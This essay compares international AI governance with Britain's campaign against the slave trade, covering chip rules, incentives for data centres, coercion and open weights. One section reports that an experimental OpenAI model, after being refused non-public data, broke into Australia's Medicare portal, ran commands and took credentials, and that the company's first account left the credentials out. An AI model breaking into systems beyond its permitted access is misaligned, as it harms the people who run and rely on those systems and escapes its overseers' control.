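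A developer can do much the same as slavers who changed flags by renting chips in a country outside the agreement. Moving a data centre takes far longer than changing a flag, but renting space in one does not. The American chip rule of November 2026 addresses this with a test based on where the buyer has its headquarters, much as the judges at Freetown looked at where a shipowner lived. The test would fail, as theirs did, when the foreign address was genuine.

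The Australian government is encouraging AI firms to train models in the country, Information Age reports, in the belief that this would give its authorities more "access and influence". Australia would gain something like the powers a flag state has over its ships. But a government that competes for data centres also has a reason to promise light rules, as flag-of-convenience states do to attract shipowners.

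*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compared a single world body with separate arrangements, drawing on the history of trade and other regimes, and found that much depends on how well governments design the central body. Britain settled for separate treaties after its plan for a central league failed. The treaties began working within a few years, but slavers could evade them by sailing under flags they didn't cover.

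Coercion is the part of the precedent that fits AI least. Britain used force against Portugal and Brazil, and backed down when France and the United States objected. The reluctant states on AI are the strongest ones, and no state has the superiority over the United States and China that Britain's navy gave it over Brazil. Force would therefore work only against weak outsiders, which are the least likely to be building the most dangerous systems.

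### An outsider harmed: Australia in 2026

Britain, the strongest naval power, pressed a rule against the slave trade on weaker states. Australia has the opposite problem, because the harm came from a company in the leading AI state.

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI model was working on a training task about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model was never intended for release and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which relays the company's account, the model ran commands there, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote its own files. OpenAI found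 no evidence that it had accessed anyone's medical records.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, while reviewing past training runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The team wrote to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The prime minister's office did not hear for nine days, according to government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out.

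At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without that email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). A British captain off Africa could see the irons and smell the hold of a slave ship, but the main evidence of this breach was in the company's own records. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 processors to search them. By then it had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. No outside government could have done that search without the company's help.

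The company's first account was also wrong or incomplete. In its September email, OpenAI told Services Australia that the review had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. But OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. The mistake may well have been honest, but a government that depends on the developer's report cannot easily catch such mistakes.

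Australia also had little law to rely on. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no American law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. OpenAI had sent the European Commission a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. A 15-day deadline in Australia, counted from 12 August, would have passed two weeks before OpenAI wrote. Australian police opened no criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

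Australia could still use access to its market as leverage. OpenAI apologised and sent Kwon to Sydney, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator that could issue fines, and standards that include rapid notice of "misaligned behavior". The standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in the country (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). The government plans to bring them to parliament in 2027. Officials also suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models doing harm.

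These measures would probably have forced OpenAI to report sooner, because it sells ChatGPT in Australia. They would do little about a developer that sells nothing there, even though its agents could reach an Australian website just as easily. Closing that gap would require the developer's home government to act, and neither the White House accord nor the American channel with China gives Australia a right to any information.

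*Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that major change in global institutions "requires crisis". The Australian breach fits this on a small scale, since a minor incident gave the Australian government momentum to create a regulator. It had no obvious effect in Washington, where Trump continued to oppose global rules. The Vienna declaration was made without such a crisis, after petitions in Britain and at a peace conference called for other reasons.

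### Binding oneself first

Parliament banned British slaving in 1807, before the government began seriously pressing other states to do the same. Foreign critics could still point to slavery in Jamaica, but not to a legal British slave trade. The leading AI states have done nothing comparable. American companies' promises are voluntary, and China has mostly regulated at home while supporting only loose coordination abroad. The EU has bound its own market, but it has few frontier developers, so it looks more like Denmark, which abolished the trade early and had little of it to lose.

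*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises the United States to concentrate on domestic governance, partly because America is more likely to seize a brief opening for international cooperation if it already has practices that work. Britain's experience supports this. The paper also recommends that private bodies do the governing, because they cross borders more easily than governments. The slave-trade campaign does not support this second argument. British bankers and insurers crossed borders easily, and some of them used that freedom to back slavers under foreign flags.

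American politicians usually object to AI regulation by arguing that rivals would pull ahead. Lawfare, a legal publication, quotes Senator Ted Cruz saying that the way to beat China is to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Mark Zuckerberg made a similar case to the Senate in 2018 about facial recognition. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but so did the Liverpool merchants, who were right that rivals would gain in sugar.

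Abolition cost Britain exports, but Britain could bear the loss because its safety did not depend on sugar and its navy stayed as strong as before. A government that expects AI to decide the next war would be giving up military strength, which Britain never had to do, and it would want the other side to stop at the same moment. This is probably the strongest reason to doubt that an AI power will follow the example of 1807 by stopping first.

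### Who suffers when a state refuses

The victims of the slave trade were almost never citizens of the states that allowed it, so banning it did little for a government's own public, and Britain had to pay or threaten other governments to get them to act. A badly controlled AI system could harm the country that built it, so that country's government has its own reason to want limits.

*The Selfish Moratorium* considers why states might want a pause on superintelligence for their own sake, in contrast to the prevailing view in Washington and Beijing that whoever pauses alone loses everything. If governments shared the essay's view of the danger, they would need much less pressure than Portugal did. They would still need proof that the others had stopped, so the pause would depend on inspection.

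On this point the Montréal Protocol is a better precedent than Vienna, because ozone loss threatened its signatories too. Schwab thinks it worked because scientists gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators to act on. She would like tests of AI capabilities to have legal force in the same way, but concedes that benchmarks have been hard to set because the systems change so fast.

Shared danger also does not make all states equally keen to cooperate. *Silicon Sovereigns* reports that a UN advisory body looked at several prominent efforts to govern AI internationally and found that the G7 countries belonged to all of them, while more than a hundred states belonged to none. It adds that many people in developing countries worry more about being left behind than about misuse. Those countries have as much to fear from a catastrophe as anyone, but they can already see the harm of being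 excluded.

### Copies and time

Capturing a slave ship ended its voyage, but seizing a computer that holds a model's weights doesn't stop the model from being used if someone else has a copy. Vermeer found that controls on non-physical things, such as secrecy laws, are often necessary but not sufficient, and that effective regimes mostly monitor physical things. The closest AI equivalent of a ship is the chip. Chips are a useful target while a developer is training a large model, but once the developer publishes the weights, regulators are in much the same position as the Royal Navy off Cuba after a slave ship had landed its captives.

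Britain also had time. It took eighteen years to get from a search treaty with Spain to an equipment clause, and another twenty-seven to bring in the United States. Scher and colleagues estimated a year ago that Chinese companies were six months behind the leaders. Their estimate compares companies, not closed models with open ones, but Chinese developers often publish their weights, so the estimate gives a rough idea of how soon a capability that only the leaders have might be free to download.

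Even Britain's fastest success was slow by comparison. Portugal signed its new treaty three years after Palmerston ordered the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships. If the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that took 10,000 chips to train when the pressure began would take about 370 three years later. Brazil held out for five years after the Aberdeen Act, and over that period the number would fall to about 41. Training methods may not keep improving that quickly, but even if the requirement only halved each year, it would fall to about 310 chips in five years.
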